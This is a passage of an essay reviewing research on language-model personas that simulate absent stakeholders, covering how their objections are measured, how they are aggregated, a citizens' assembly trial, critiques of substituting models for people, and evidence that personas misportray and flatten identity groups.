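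These rates look high, but a few random flags could produce them. Suppose the groups make no difference and the tool flags each risk for each group independently with probability q. Among n groups, the chance that at least two differ is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ − qⁿ.

With nine groups and q = 0.05, this puts about 37% of risks in conflict even though no group has a distinct view. With two groups it would be under 10%, and with 20 groups 64%. The measure therefore rises as a developer lists more stakeholders. To match the published rates by chance alone, q would have to be about 13% for fraud detection, 3% for medical diagnosis and 9% for autonomous vehicles.

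The strict paraphrase rule can make this worse. Suppose the tool predicts a risk from any given paraphrase 80% of the time, whichever group the description names. If all six paraphrases produce some prediction, the rule keeps the risk for a group with probability 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Nine groups would then disagree about the risk 94% of the time, although the tool treats them all alike. Real predictions are probably less independent than this calculation assumes, because one model makes them all from similar sentences, and that would lower the 94% figure.

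Instability can also hide conflict. Most of the labels across the three applications were "not a risk". Of the 47 risks on the medical list, 37 were undisputed, but many of those may have appeared in one or two paraphrases and then failed the test for all nine groups, which the measure counts as agreement.

A simple control would be to run the system on nine copies of the same group, each with its own paraphrases. If nine batches of surgeons conflicted on half of the risks, a similar rate among surgeons, nurses and patients would be little evidence that those groups differ. Reporting the share of pairs that disagree would also help. When one group disagrees with the other eight, 8 of the 36 pairs disagree, and when the groups split four against five, 20 do, but the published measure counts both cases as a single conflict.

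Yadav and colleagues don't compare these results with the views of real surgeons, patients or bank customers. They acknowledge that their stakeholders are synthetic and leave feedback from real stakeholders to future work. Their counts therefore measure how the tool responds to group names, and can't show that the groups themselves disagree.

### Fitting a model's ratings to those of lay people

Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) compared a model's risk ratings with people's in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*. They wanted to compare thousands of policy combinations for reducing harms from AI in the news media, which would have required far more human ratings than they could collect. They used short stories about such harms, set a few years in the future. People without special expertise rated each story from 1 to 5 for severity, magnitude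 (how many people the harm could affect) and plausibility.

The first dataset has 234 stories covering 39 types of impact, with about six or seven raters per story. Those raters barely agreed, with an average reliability score of 0.07, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The team therefore recruited 109 Americans to each rate six of 18 stories on political manipulation, unemployment and media sensationalism. This gave about 36 ratings per story and much steadier averages.

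The team tried several models and rewrote the prompt, but did not train a model on these ratings. They used the first dataset to see what worked and the 18 stories as a test. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, had a correlation with people's ratings of 0.79 for severity, 0.71 for magnitude and 0.62 for plausibility. This is good evidence that the model's ratings are informative, but 18 stories are too few to estimate the correlations precisely. If each correlation compares 18 averages, the 95% interval runs from about 0.52 to 0.92 for severity and from 0.21 to 0.84 for plausibility.

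The model was less accurate on stories that people disagreed about. Some of that difference may be an artefact, because an average of widely scattered ratings is less certain. Even so, a developer would get the least reliable ratings on the risks where stakeholders are most likely to conflict.

A correlation also doesn't show whether the scores are at the right level. When Barnett and colleagues ran the same task on two of Anthropic's Claude models, the scores were consistently lower than o3-mini's, but the estimated improvement from a policy did not differ significantly between models. Such ratings may therefore be fine for comparing two drafts but unreliable for a rule such as "revise anything above 4".

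The team found no significant differences between demographic groups, either in people's ratings or in how well the model matched those ratings. But only about 13 of the 109 raters were Black and about 13 were Asian, so the study could have detected only large differences. The raters were also recruited from the general public, and a journalist who has lost her job to AI might rate the unemployment stories quite differently.

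The prompt has the model simulate a panel of five judges who each rate every story, including a venture capitalist, a mother worried about her family's safety and a professor of communication. The team could then use whichever combination of judges best matched the human average, for example by taking severity from one judge and magnitude from another. If the mother's severity ratings didn't improve the match, the system could ignore them. This is reasonable for estimating an average, but stakeholder critique needs the dissent that this method treats as error.

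### Agents that talk to each other agree too soon

Neither system has its stakeholders talk to each other. When simulated people talk, they tend to agree more than real people would. *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 2,832 Americans in 708 groups of four, covering 107 topics. Each person privately rated a statement from −2.5 (certainly disagree) to +2.5 (certainly agree), then wrote short posts and chatted with each of the other three in turn. At the end, everyone privately rated the statement again.

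Language models then played the same people, each given one person's demographic details, initial opinion and first post. The team measured the spread of opinions in each group before and after the discussion, using the standard deviation. For example, if a group starts at −2.5, −0.5, +0.5 and +2.5 and ends with two members at −0.5 and two at +0.5, the spread falls from about 1.8 to 0.5. The spread hardly changed on average in the human groups, but it fell substantially in the simulated groups, in both public posts and private ratings.

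Errors that build up during the conversation are probably part of the reason. When GPT-5-mini wrote only the next message in a real conversation, its stance differed from the person's by 1.04 points on average. When the agents wrote nearly the whole conversation, the difference rose to 1.28, and every other model got worse too. A stubborn person's messages stay firm, but an agent replying to another agent may be reading a message that is already too mild, and then write a milder one.

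The convergence results come from seven topics with a scientifically accepted answer, such as whether the planets' positions at birth can influence personality. Some of the agreement may therefore come from models returning to the accepted answer, and it could be weaker on a question of competing interests. Training a small Llama model on human messages brought its convergence much closer to that of the human groups, though it still converged more than they did.

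Stakeholder systems should record each objection before the simulated stakeholders talk to each other. If a simulated refugee and landlord first discuss a requirement for three years of local rental history, they might settle on two, which still excludes the refugee. Questioning them separately doesn't guarantee varied answers, though. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of human experts' on average, but the personas may have agreed with each other because they were less varied than real experts.

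How simulated stakeholders communicate can also affect which risks they raise. In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) had them pass lists of risks through different networks. Risks from a hierarchy like a company's reporting lines scored 2.95 out of 5 for novelty, while those from a network of close clusters with a few links between them scored 3.18. The difference is small. The team's plausible explanation is that simulated middle managers may have toned down unusual warnings from end users.

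### What each way of combining objections does

After collecting objections, the system has to turn them into one revision. In an invented example, a hospital asks a chatbot to write its rule for using the surgery assistant, software that decides whether to recommend surgery. Draft A requires a surgeon to check the software's decision only when it recommends surgery. Draft B requires a surgeon to check every decision. Draft C is like A, but a surgeon also checks a refusal if the patient asks. Simulated stakeholders rate how badly each draft would affect them, from 1 (hardly at all) to 5 (severely).

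| | Draft A | Draft B | Draft C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeons | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Administrators | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Patients with chronic conditions | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Average | **2.00** | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| Average with patients counted twice | 2.50 | **2.25** | 2.50 |
| Worst rating | 4 | 4 | **3** |

The same ratings lead to three different drafts, so choosing a rule is partly an ethical decision.

The easiest option is to combine all the objections, as the Illinois system does with its group feedback. This keeps every objection but gives more influence to groups that write more. In *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark on public comments about proposed US regulations, a model writes as seven kinds of commenter. The law firm persona typically produces 15 to 30 claims, while the individual produces 10 to 20, and the benchmark pools them without correcting for the difference. Limiting each group to its two or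 three most serious objections would reduce this imbalance.

Joining also leaves the revising model to settle the conflict, and the revision may not mention that there was one. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and mid-sized models two opposed personas of equal standing, such as a buyer and a seller. When asked directly, the models said the two were incompatible 72% of the time, but only 22% of their answers to ordinary tasks stated this. In 45% of answers they followed one persona. Another 30% were compromises, and 35% of those still leaned to one side. With the buyer and seller, 48% of answers followed the buyer and 14% the seller. Reading two objections isn't quite the same as taking on two personas, and a model judge assigned these labels. Still, a revision that looks balanced could well favour one stakeholder.

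Averaging makes the trade-off explicit. As *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) shows for stakeholders with linear preferences, scoring an outcome x by the average of their preference vectors uᵢ gives the same result as averaging their individual scores:

⟨x, (1/m) Σ uᵢ⟩ = (1/m) Σ ⟨x, uᵢ⟩.

Choosing the highest score therefore maximises total welfare, as a utilitarian would. But the method first scales every person's preferences to the same length, so it ignores how strongly each person feels, as does the vote in Explore-Generate-Simulate. Even without scaling, an average can let several small conveniences outweigh one serious harm. Draft A wins in the table for this reason, and a revision based on the average would leave patients with no way to challenge a refusal.

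A developer can correct for this by weighting the groups, but then has to justify the weights. *The Last Vote* (2025) proposes weights for seven groups, including affected communities and industry, based partly on expertise and impact. It converts each group's score into a weight with a softmax function, which divides the exponential of that score by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. If one of two groups scores 2 and the other 0, the first gets 88% of the weight. Patients might score high on impact and low on formal expertise, so the importance given to each factor could decide whether their objections have much effect.

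Barnett and colleagues show how much weights can change a result. Their system scores a set of policies by predicted harm reduction, expert estimates of cost and public support. With equal weights, it usually chose a single policy and lowered predicted severity by 1.28 points. With all the weight on harm reduction, it chose 11 policies on average and lowered predicted severity by 1.76 points. However, those 11 often included policies that the experts considered unworkable.

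Risks can also be weighted by how the stakeholder who raised them is connected to the others. Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia found that prioritising risks from well-connected stakeholders favoured familiar problems, while prioritising risks from stakeholders who link otherwise separate groups raised the novelty score from 3.18 to 3.48. A simulated parent, for instance, raised the danger of a child relying too heavily on a chatbot. However, the team evaluated only risks that matched ones raised by human practitioners, so the scores don't show whether the method finds dangers the practitioners missed. Of the practitioners' 244 risks, 108 had a match.

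Maximin, which Liu and colleagues considered for their audience votes, protects the worst-off stakeholder. In the table it selects draft C, which gives patients a way to challenge a refusal and places a modest burden on surgeons. The rule is attractive when one group could suffer serious harm, but it is very sensitive to noise. If each of nine simulated groups has a 5% chance of raising a severe false alarm about a draft, at least one will do so 37% of the time, and that alarm can decide the outcome and may make the answer needlessly cautious. Running the simulation several times and acting only on objections that recur would help, though it could discard a real danger that the model rarely mentions. Barnett and colleagues leave objectives that protect the worst-off to future work. *Fair Agents* (2026), a framework for personalisation systems with several stakeholders, still lists combining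 their concerns fairly as a research challenge.

The remaining option is to keep the dissent visible. The chatbot could recommend draft C and add that patients who don't know they can ask for a review would still be at risk, while surgeons may object to the extra work. The hospital can then decide to tell every patient about the right to a review, which wasn't in any of the drafts. Yadav and colleagues built an interactive display for a similar purpose. It draws lines between stakeholders who conflict and shows the rules behind each conflict.

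The form of the prompt probably affects whether this works. When Lee, Kum and colleagues named two separate personas in the prompt, the models more often answered for each in turn. When the prompt blended the personas' traits without naming them, the models more often followed one side. A revising model should therefore receive the objections under each group's name rather than as a single summary. The final answer must also say that a model wrote the objections, or the hospital may mistake a random flag for a complaint from its patients.

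## Speaking for absent people in a citizens' assembly

In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) built a tool for citizens' assemblies, where members of the public learn about an issue, question experts and agree on recommendations. The tool simulates objections from people who have a stake in the outcome but aren't in the room. The assembly can accept or ignore these objections, whereas in the systems described so far, a model decides what to do with them.

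The name comes from a therapy technique in which an empty chair stands for an absent person. At an earlier student assembly, Fulay and Roy had seen participants struggle to play assigned characters convincingly, so they had a language model play the characters instead.

### From a transcript to an objection

The tool transcribes a group's conversation as it happens. GPT-4o then receives the transcript and a short description of the assembly, and invents three stakeholders whose perspectives are missing. The prompt says that none can be undergraduates and at least one must care little about sustainability, the topic of the trial. Each has a name, age, income, job, political leaning and life story. The participants choose one of the three to hear from, so they can avoid the one they least want to hear.

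A second prompt has GPT-4o write in the first person about what the stakeholder agrees with, disagrees with and finds missing, in about 150 words each. The prompt also includes an instruction not to be overly polite or positive, which is sensible because simulated speakers tend to be agreeable. A third prompt produces a question for one of the assembly's experts. In one example, the simulated owner of a small local business objects that idealistic students may overlook economic realities, and asks how the university could work with businesses like theirs.

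These personas don't draw on any real person's testimony. The business owner's complaint is GPT-4o's guess at how such a person would react to a conversation among students. Fulay and Roy did not ask business owners or university staff whether the personas represented them well, so the trial can't show whether the objections were accurate.

### The campus trial

The trial took place at a three-day student assembly on how a university should meet its climate commitments. Citizens' assemblies usually choose delegates by lottery, but this one didn't. Its 19 paid delegates were therefore young, educated and already keen on sustainability, and no university staff took part. These gaps made the assembly a good place to try a tool for finding missing perspectives.

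The delegates worked in four groups and had an hour to write questions for a panel of experts. For the first half hour they worked without the personas while the tool transcribed their discussion. Facilitators then introduced the tool, and each group discussed whether to take a persona's concerns into account.

Delegates gave the tool 6.16 for sparking discussion about missing perspectives and 5.61 for usefulness, on a scale that appears to run from 1 to 7. Several said it raised points they had overlooked, and one described these as "blind spots on demand". The life stories made abstract concerns more concrete. After reading about Tony, a simulated business owner, one delegate explained that Tony did care about climate change but couldn't afford to act on it. The four facilitators found the tool fast and easy to use, and one thought it made the delegates more candid with each other.

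Some of the simulated concerns reached the final list of questions. One group asked how smaller institutions could afford sustainable practices, and another asked how the university's policies might affect nearby small businesses. Both were clear variations on questions from the personas.

However, the groups left out most of the AI-generated questions, which had the lowest reported rating (5.42). Delegates found them too general or already covered by their own. This may be partly because GPT-4o was prompted to keep the questions "relatively general" and not too specific to the stakeholder's background. That instruction removes much of what a facilities worker, for example, could add to a discussion among students.

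One delegate had a more basic worry, that the tool could stifle diverse voices by becoming a poor substitute for bringing them in. The delegate wanted it to list missing points without presenting them as a person's views. A facilitator suggested describing the exercise openly as role-play. According to the abstract of a later version of *The Empty Chair*, listed by the NeurIPS conference, participants and facilitators doubted whether models could accurately portray different groups, especially underrepresented ones.

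### What 19 delegates can show

The trial shows that the tool can run during a live discussion and that people will engage with its output. The adopted questions are the best evidence that it affected the discussion, because they record what delegates did, not just what delegates thought of the activity.

The study can't show that the personas caused the benefit. After half an hour on their questions, the delegates got another half hour and an explicit instruction to think about absent people. A facilitator who asked "Who will this affect that isn't here?" might also have led them to small businesses. Fulay and Roy suggest a role-playing activity as a comparison, but a plain question from the facilitator would be more useful because it takes almost no effort. The researchers could also compare each group's questions before and after it saw the personas, to separate new concerns from those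 already on the list.

The same problem affects the survey on attitudes. Delegates' empathy towards people with different views on sustainability rose from 5.47 before the assembly to 6.11 shortly after the activity. Their reported ability to hear and respect conflicting arguments rose from 5.37 to 6.00. But the delegates had also spent the day in other discussions, and Fulay and Roy say they can't attribute the changes to the tool alone.

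*Consensus or Diversity?*, a 2026 follow-up by Xia, Wang and colleagues, adds a comparison. Sixteen master's students in the Netherlands discussed compulsory home energy improvements and offshore wind power in groups of four. In one session, an AI introduced a persona representing people missing from the discussion every few minutes, with counterarguments backed by documents. In the other, it summarised the discussion and looked for common ground. The team built the personas from a Dutch survey of more than 12,000 people by grouping similar respondents and having a model write a profile of each group. This links them to real opinions, unlike the campus personas.

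The students rated the persona AI higher than the consensus AI for bringing in and balancing arguments, at 5.17 against 3.98. Most groups moved to a more moderate average position with the persona AI, while two of the four moved further in their original direction with the consensus AI. Respect and empathy for other opinions hardly differed between the two AIs, which is another reason not to credit the personas with the rise in empathy on campus.

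With four groups, these results are only suggestive, and Xia and colleagues call them descriptive. Every session used an AI, so the difference could come partly from the consensus AI pulling people towards the majority. The study also didn't test an AI that presented the same counterarguments without a persona, so it can't show whether a simulated person adds anything to a well-chosen list of opposing arguments.

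### What a simulated participant can't do

Even an accurate persona might be a bad substitute for a real participant. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviews 16 papers and products that propose or test using language models in place of human participants in research and AI development. The reasons they mention include speed (14 of the 16), lower costs (eight), more diverse data (eight) and protecting participants from harm (six). Constitutional AI is one of the 16, because it replaces some human feedback with a model's.

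Some of the team's objections are practical. Models invent facts, reflect the attitudes of the period when they were trained, and struggle to reproduce minority opinions. Better models might overcome these problems. But Agnew and colleagues argue that participation also means sharing power, which a better model can't provide. A simulated participant can't withhold information, drop out, complain, resist, or report wrongdoing to a regulator or a journalist, as a real one can, so control passes to whoever runs the simulation. By the same reasoning, it can't consent to a decision or bargain over one, because it has no power to refuse.

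They also argue that researchers understand participants partly by imagining themselves in the same position, and that this is much less credible with a language model. The campus personas have this problem. If a real business owner says a policy is too expensive, a delegate can ask which costs are too high and learn something about an actual business. Tony has no real business, so his answer would be another guess by the model.

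Agnew and colleagues don't rule out every use of simulation. They want the people concerned to help set the agenda, monitor whether the simulation reflects their concerns, and have ways to object and seek redress. They say that if a community might prefer not to take part, developers should ask it. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) similarly argues that, in behavioural research, simulations can complement human participants but not replace them.

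### When the alternative is silence

Defenders of tools like the Empty Chair can reply that the absent people often wouldn't have been there anyway. To explain when this is a good reason to simulate them, Mills and Sætra, in *Algorithms in the room* (2025), distinguish perspectives that decision-makers merely overlook from those they would reject even if they heard them. Simulation can help with overlooked perspectives, especially when time or money rules out inviting people. The students seem to have merely overlooked small businesses, since some groups took up those businesses' concerns once a persona raised them.

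When decision-makers oppose a group's interests, more information about the group does little to help it. A simulation can make matters worse by letting them appear to have included people they still ignore. If the university had already decided not to help local businesses with costs, a report that it had "considered" Tony would make the decision look fairer without changing it.

Mills and Sætra also point out that people who need a simulation because they know so little about a group are badly placed to notice the simulation's mistakes. The students could judge whether a facilities worker's comments were interesting, but probably not whether they were right.

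The campus is also a weak example of people who can't be consulted, because facilities staff work there and the organisers could presumably have invited a few of them or collected their comments beforehand. The defence is stronger for people whom organisers can't identify or reach in time.

Real testimony can also lose its detail after a consultation. *Filling the Empty Chair* (Blom, 2025), a master's thesis written with the city of Rotterdam, describes a housing consultation that reduced children's detailed views to three general recommendations. Blom interviewed 12 young adults for about half an hour each, built personas from the transcripts, and had civil servants question the personas about the future of the city's neighbourhood centres. One persona, a freelance illustrator, wanted a quiet place to work with no pressure to socialise, which a planner hoping for a lively meeting place might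 not expect.

Blom found that personas based on full interviews kept more nuance than those based on ordinary municipal documents, but the civil servants still worried about accuracy and about replacing direct contact. The interviewees also came from Blom's own social network, so they are a narrow sample. However, the simulation followed a consultation, and the city could invite the interviewees to correct what the personas say, which answers part of the criticism.

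Another defence is that a prompt to consider someone needn't claim to speak for them. *Simulating multiple human perspectives in socio-ecological systems using large language models* (Zeng, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the user plays one stakeholder while models play the others. In the demonstration, a user playing a researcher was frustrated when simulated institutions didn't adopt technically sound advice on land use. The user learned something about a researcher's position without anyone claiming that a particular researcher would feel the same.

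The delegate who wanted a list of missing points had a simpler way to avoid a false claim. But a list would leave out the life stories, which other delegates valued because they made a persona seem like a real person with a real problem. Those stories make readers care about a simulated person, and they also make it easier to mistake the simulation for testimony.

### Private answers, where nobody would have been consulted

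Several of the arguments about participation in an assembly change when a landlord asks a chatbot for a screening rule. The landlord was never going to consult a refugee about it, and the chatbot can't consult one without disclosing a private conversation.

The complaint that a simulated person can't consent or withdraw is much weaker here, because no real applicant gives up a place in the conversation. But a real applicant could still object to how the model portrays her. If the simulated refugee has lost her papers, the revised rule might include advice to run extra identity checks on all refugees. The real applicant would then be harmed by a stereotype she never had a chance to correct.

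The inability to bargain matters more, because a simulated applicant can't turn down a compromise written by the revising model, as a real one could. But a revision can leave some decisions to the real person. If it requires the landlord to ask before phoning a previous address, an applicant who has left an abusive home can refuse, whether or not the model understood her situation. An offer to consider other evidence, without a fixed list, similarly lets applicants choose what to provide. These revisions depend less on the accuracy of the simulation than revisions that decide what applicants need.

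Accountability is worse in a private chat than it was on campus. The delegates saw the objections, argued about them and rejected most of the questions. The landlord may see only the finished rule, and the applicants won't see the objections at all, so an invented concern could change the rule without anyone noticing. Even if the landlord sees the objections, he probably knows too little about refugees' lives to spot errors in them.

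Whether simulation becomes an excuse not to consult people depends on the user. The landlord has no consultation planned, but a hospital drafting a rule about surgery could talk to its patients, and it might feel no need to if the assistant's answer already seems to address their objections. For a user like the hospital, the assistant should present the objections as questions for patients and recommend asking them before the rule takes effect.

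One defence of simulation is that the absent person would otherwise go unheard. This defence is strongest in the landlord's case, but it only supports considering the refugee, not imitating her. A checklist from a housing charity that works with refugees would also bring in refugees' concerns, and it would draw on what real applicants have reported. A simulation is easier to justify for requests that no such checklist covers.

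The life stories are also harder to defend here. On campus they helped people care about a problem, but in a private revision the only reader may be another model. In that case, the first-person voice is worth keeping only if it produces better objections than a plain request to list who could be harmed and how.

The argument for participation applies almost fully to the developer, who decides which groups the assistant will consider, writes the persona prompts and perhaps trains a model on thousands of the resulting revisions. These choices affect far more people than a single landlord's rule, and the developer has time to consult people before making them. A developer could pay refugees and housing advisers to help choose the groups, review a sample of the objections and report harmful answers after release. This would give them some of the influence that Agnew and colleagues ask for, without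 requiring them to read anyone's private conversations.

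## Personas compared with the people they imitate

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared personas with real group members, which the campus trial did not do. They put the same questions to personas, to members of each group and to outsiders, who answered as they imagined a member would. They could then check whether the personas' answers were more like the members' or the outsiders'.

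### Three sets of answers

The team recruited 3,200 people in the United States and covered 16 identities, defined by race, gender, race and gender together, age, or disability. For each identity, 100 members answered as themselves and 100 outsiders imitated them. Four language models each gave 100 answers to the same questions when prompted to speak from the perspective of, for example, a non-binary person living in America.

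The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Meta's Llama-2-Chat and Wizard-Vicuna-Uncensored, all in versions from mid-2023. Newer models have replaced them, but the results are directly relevant to MATRIX and the Illinois forecasts, which both used models from the Wizard-Vicuna family.

People and models answered in their own words. One question was about what it is like to have a particular identity in American society today, and two were about political opinions on topics such as immigration and gun regulation. In other tasks, they explained whether a message was toxic, or they rewrote a complaint in a positive light.

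Wang and colleagues compared the answers using six measures. Two count shared words and word pairs, two compare sentence embeddings, and two compare five-point ratings of qualities such as how hard an answer makes life sound. With four models, this gives 24 tests for one question and 48 for two.

### Personas that sound like outsiders

On the question about living with an identity, personas were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 16 of 24 tests for non-binary people, 18 of 24 for people with impaired vision and 23 of 24 for White people. On the political questions, this was true in more than half of the 48 tests for non-binary people (32), people with impaired vision (27), members of Generation Z (27) and women (26), but in only 15 for White people.

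In one answer about immigration, GPT-4, writing as a person with impaired vision, wrote that it couldn't fully see images of crowds at the border and relied on sounds and descriptions. A sighted person might well expect a blind person to mention this, but it has little to do with immigration policy.

Wang and colleagues attribute misportrayal to the training text, which rarely records who wrote it. A phrase such as "a blind person" often appears in text about blind people, and outsiders write at least as much of that text as blind people do. They suggest that White people seldom mention their own race, so explicit mentions tend to come from others, and that other people often discuss non-binary people and people with impaired vision. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment compared answers and did not trace them to particular texts.

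If the explanation is right, it applies to many of the groups that stakeholder critique is meant to help. Journalists, officials and charities write a great deal about refugees and people leaving abusive homes, and their concerns can differ from those of the people they write about. Wang and colleagues give the example of autism, where relatives and carers may advocate medical treatment while autistic people prefer accommodations and less stigma. A simulated autistic person who repeats the carers' view would move the revised answer away from what autistic people want.

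The 24 tests aren't independent, because they reuse the same answers to a single question. Members' and outsiders' answers also often did not differ significantly, and in those cases it may mean little that a persona was closer to the outsiders.

The variety of the human answers can affect the result too. Let x be the embedding of a persona's answer and y the embedding of a person's answer, both scaled to length 1, and let μ be the average of the group's embeddings. The average cosine distance between the persona's answer and the group's answers is then

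½‖x − μ‖² + ½ · average of ‖y − μ‖².

The first term measures how far the persona is from the centre of the group, and the second measures only how much the group's members differ from each other. If members draw on their own lives and so vary more than their imitators, this measure will place the persona closer to the imitators even when it is equally far from the centres of both groups. The measure based on average ratings doesn't have this problem, which is a good reason to use several measures.

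Some participants probably used a chatbot to write their answers. One of the researchers read a sample of the human answers and estimated that a language model had written six of the 100 imitations of non-binary people, but only two of the 100 answers from non-binary people. This could distort the two measures based on the closest human answer, since a persona's closest match may be another model's text. Those measures account for eight of the 24 tests, and at least eight of the other 16 still place the non-binary persona closer to outsiders.

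The toxicity and rewriting tasks showed no misportrayal, but this doesn't mean the personas represented the groups well. The persona prompts barely changed the models' answers on these tasks, and members' and outsiders' answers also differed least there. When everyone gives nearly the same answer, a persona can't be much closer to one group's answers than the other's. The toxicity task also had only three messages. Atil and colleagues used thousands of posts and found that persona prompts changed how well models matched particular groups.

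### Names and interviews instead of labels

A name may work better than a demographic label, because authors' names often appear next to text they wrote. Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing "a Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre. The answers of Black personas usually moved closer to those of Black participants, though not on every model. Names did less for White personas. They also can't replace every label, since no name indicates that someone is blind, non-binary or a recent refugee.

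Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, compared nine kinds of persona prompt on five newer open models. They gave the identity as a surname and title, a plain description such as "a Hispanic woman", or a list of categories. They also either told the model to be the person, told it to think of such a person, or presented the details as answers in an interview that the model then continued.

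When the models described themselves in character, prompts that used names or interviews led to fewer words that set a group apart from White or male personas, such as "resilience" for Black personas and "heritage" for several non-White groups. Non-binary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas had the most stereotyped and least varied descriptions. The study had no human self-descriptions for comparison, so this part measures stereotyping, not accuracy.

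The team also compared the personas' answers to 100 survey questions with those of real Americans. They measured opinion distance, which is how much probability has to move between answer options, and how far, to make the two sets of answers match. The best model, OLMo-2-7B, averaged 0.12 for Black personas, 0.15 for White women and 0.16 for White men, compared with 0.25 for random answers. When the prompt stated the persona's identity explicitly, the interview format reduced the average distance across groups from 0.14 to 0.12. When the prompt used names instead, the distance was 0.14 in all three formats, so names reduced stereotyping but did not bring this model's opinions closer to people's.

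The lower distance for Black personas shows that models don't always represent marginalised groups worst. One possible reason is that Black Americans' answers to these questions were less divided than White Americans' answers, so a model that mostly gives one answer would be less wrong about them. Lutz and colleagues don't test this. Their study also doesn't include outsiders' imitations of each group, so it can't show whether newer models still resemble those imitations more than they resemble members' own answers.

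The interview format is worth trying for stakeholder critique because it takes almost no effort. A developer could present a simulated refugee's arrival date, job and last address as answers to earlier questions, then ask what the landlord's rule would mean for her.

### One answer for a varied group

Wang and colleagues found flattening more consistently than misportrayal. On nearly every measure, all four models gave less varied answers than people did. Across 100 answers to the same question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five points on the rating scale. When answering as non-binary people, the models often wrote about others ignoring their pronouns, as if everyone in the group had the same difficulty. One real participant uses both he/him and they/them, and another described misconceptions about who "qualifies" as non-binary.

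In a critique, a flattened persona would repeat the best-known complaint. Suppose one in ten refugees would object to the landlord's phone call. If ten real refugees were interviewed, the chance that at least one would mention the call is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the simulated refugee mentions it in only one run out of 100, the chance of seeing it in ten runs is about 10%, and reaching 65% would take about 105 runs. If the model always talks about lost papers instead, the objection won't appear however many times it is run.

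Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to the training objective, which they say rewards the more likely text. This explanation seems incomplete. The usual objective, cross-entropy, is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real proportions. Suppose 70% of a group hold view A and 30% hold view B. If the model gives A with probability q, the average loss is

−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q).

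This equals 0.61 when q is 0.7 and 1.39 when q is 0.99, so the objective penalises a model that nearly always gives the majority view.

*ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (Li, Li and Qiu, 2025) describes a goal that would reward a model for flattening a group's range of views. ("Das Man" is the philosopher Martin Heidegger's term for the anonymous "they" whose opinions people adopt.) Suppose 70% of a group holds one view, 30% holds another, and the model gives the majority view with probability q. If the model succeeds whenever its answer matches that of a random member of the group, its chance of success is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q). This rises from 0.58 when q is 0.7, the group's actual proportion, to 0.70 when q is 1, so the model does best by always giving the majority view.

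Training on human preferences may come closer to this goal than predicting text does, because it rewards answers that raters tend to like. That would fit with the two GPT models being especially flat. But Wizard-Vicuna-Uncensored, which lacks the usual safety training, was also flatter than people, so the flatness probably has more than one cause.

Li and colleagues measured flattening in survey answers using two questions, on abortion and unauthorised immigrants, from a 2020 American election survey. They created personas for 395 combinations of sex, race, education and religion. In the table, a subgroup counts as near-unanimous if more than 95% of its answers are the same. The match rate is the chance that a model's answer matches that of a random subgroup member, weighted to reflect the US population.

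| Source of answers | Near-unanimous subgroups, abortion | Near-unanimous subgroups, immigration | Match rate, abortion | Match rate, immigration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents | 40% | 30% | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4 | 80% | almost 100% | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80% | almost 100% | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40% | almost 100% | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Always the majority answer | 100% | 100% | 0.56 | 0.59 |

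The figures for survey respondents make people look more uniform than they are. The survey had about 6,500 respondents, an average of about 16 per subgroup. Some subgroups must have been tiny, and a subgroup of one person is always unanimous. The real difference between people and models is therefore probably larger than in the table, and the 40% for Llama 3.1 70B on abortion doesn't show that its answers were as varied as people's.

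An accuracy score such as the match rate can hide the problem. A perfect copy of the survey would score 0.44 on abortion, below GPT-4's 0.49, so a developer who picked the model with the highest match rate would choose a flat model over one that reproduced the survey perfectly.

The GPT-4 version here seems to be the same June 2023 one that Wang and colleagues used, so only the Llama results extend the finding to newer models. Lutz and colleagues found an even more extreme case in Llama-3.3-70B, which gave a single option a probability above 99.9% in 88% of its survey answers. It was good at identifying the majority view, but its opinion distance was worse than that of random answers. This can happen with the 70/30 group, where a model that puts all its probability on A misplaces 30% of it, while one that splits it evenly misplaces 20%.

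Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose less likely words more often, helps only partly. Wang and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature from 1.0 to 1.4, where it began to write nonsense. At 1.4, its answers had as many unusual words as people's but were still less varied on the other three measures.

### Describing circumstances instead of identities

Wang and colleagues also object that identity prompts essentialise, meaning they treat a group's identity as a fixed set of characteristics. A prompt that contains only an identity implies that the identity explains what the person will say. When GPT-4 commented on a friend's post as a Black woman, its openings included "Hey girl!" and "Oh, honey". As a White man, it used "Hey buddy".

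Developers sometimes use personas to get a wider range of ideas, without claiming to reproduce a group's views. The team tested whether this requires identity labels by comparing them with political leanings, personality types, star signs and short biographies that mention things like pets and favourite meals. One of the three test questions was about the harms that might come from an app for renting other people's personalities, a task similar to stakeholder critique.

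All four models could reach their widest range of answers without identity labels, usually when given random biographies. One measure partly rewarded answers for repeating details from the biography. The test counted different answers without checking whether they were useful. Wang and colleagues accept that people in different social positions may notice different harms.

Even so, the result suggests a better way to write persona prompts for critique. In the landlord's case, the developer could replace "a refugee" with "someone who has payslips but no references" or "someone whose name was never on the lease". People from many groups share these circumstances, which point to specific problems with the rule. A longer list would also make it harder for the model to repeat one familiar complaint. But somebody has to know which circumstances to list, as with the choice of groups.

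### Why a persona may object too little

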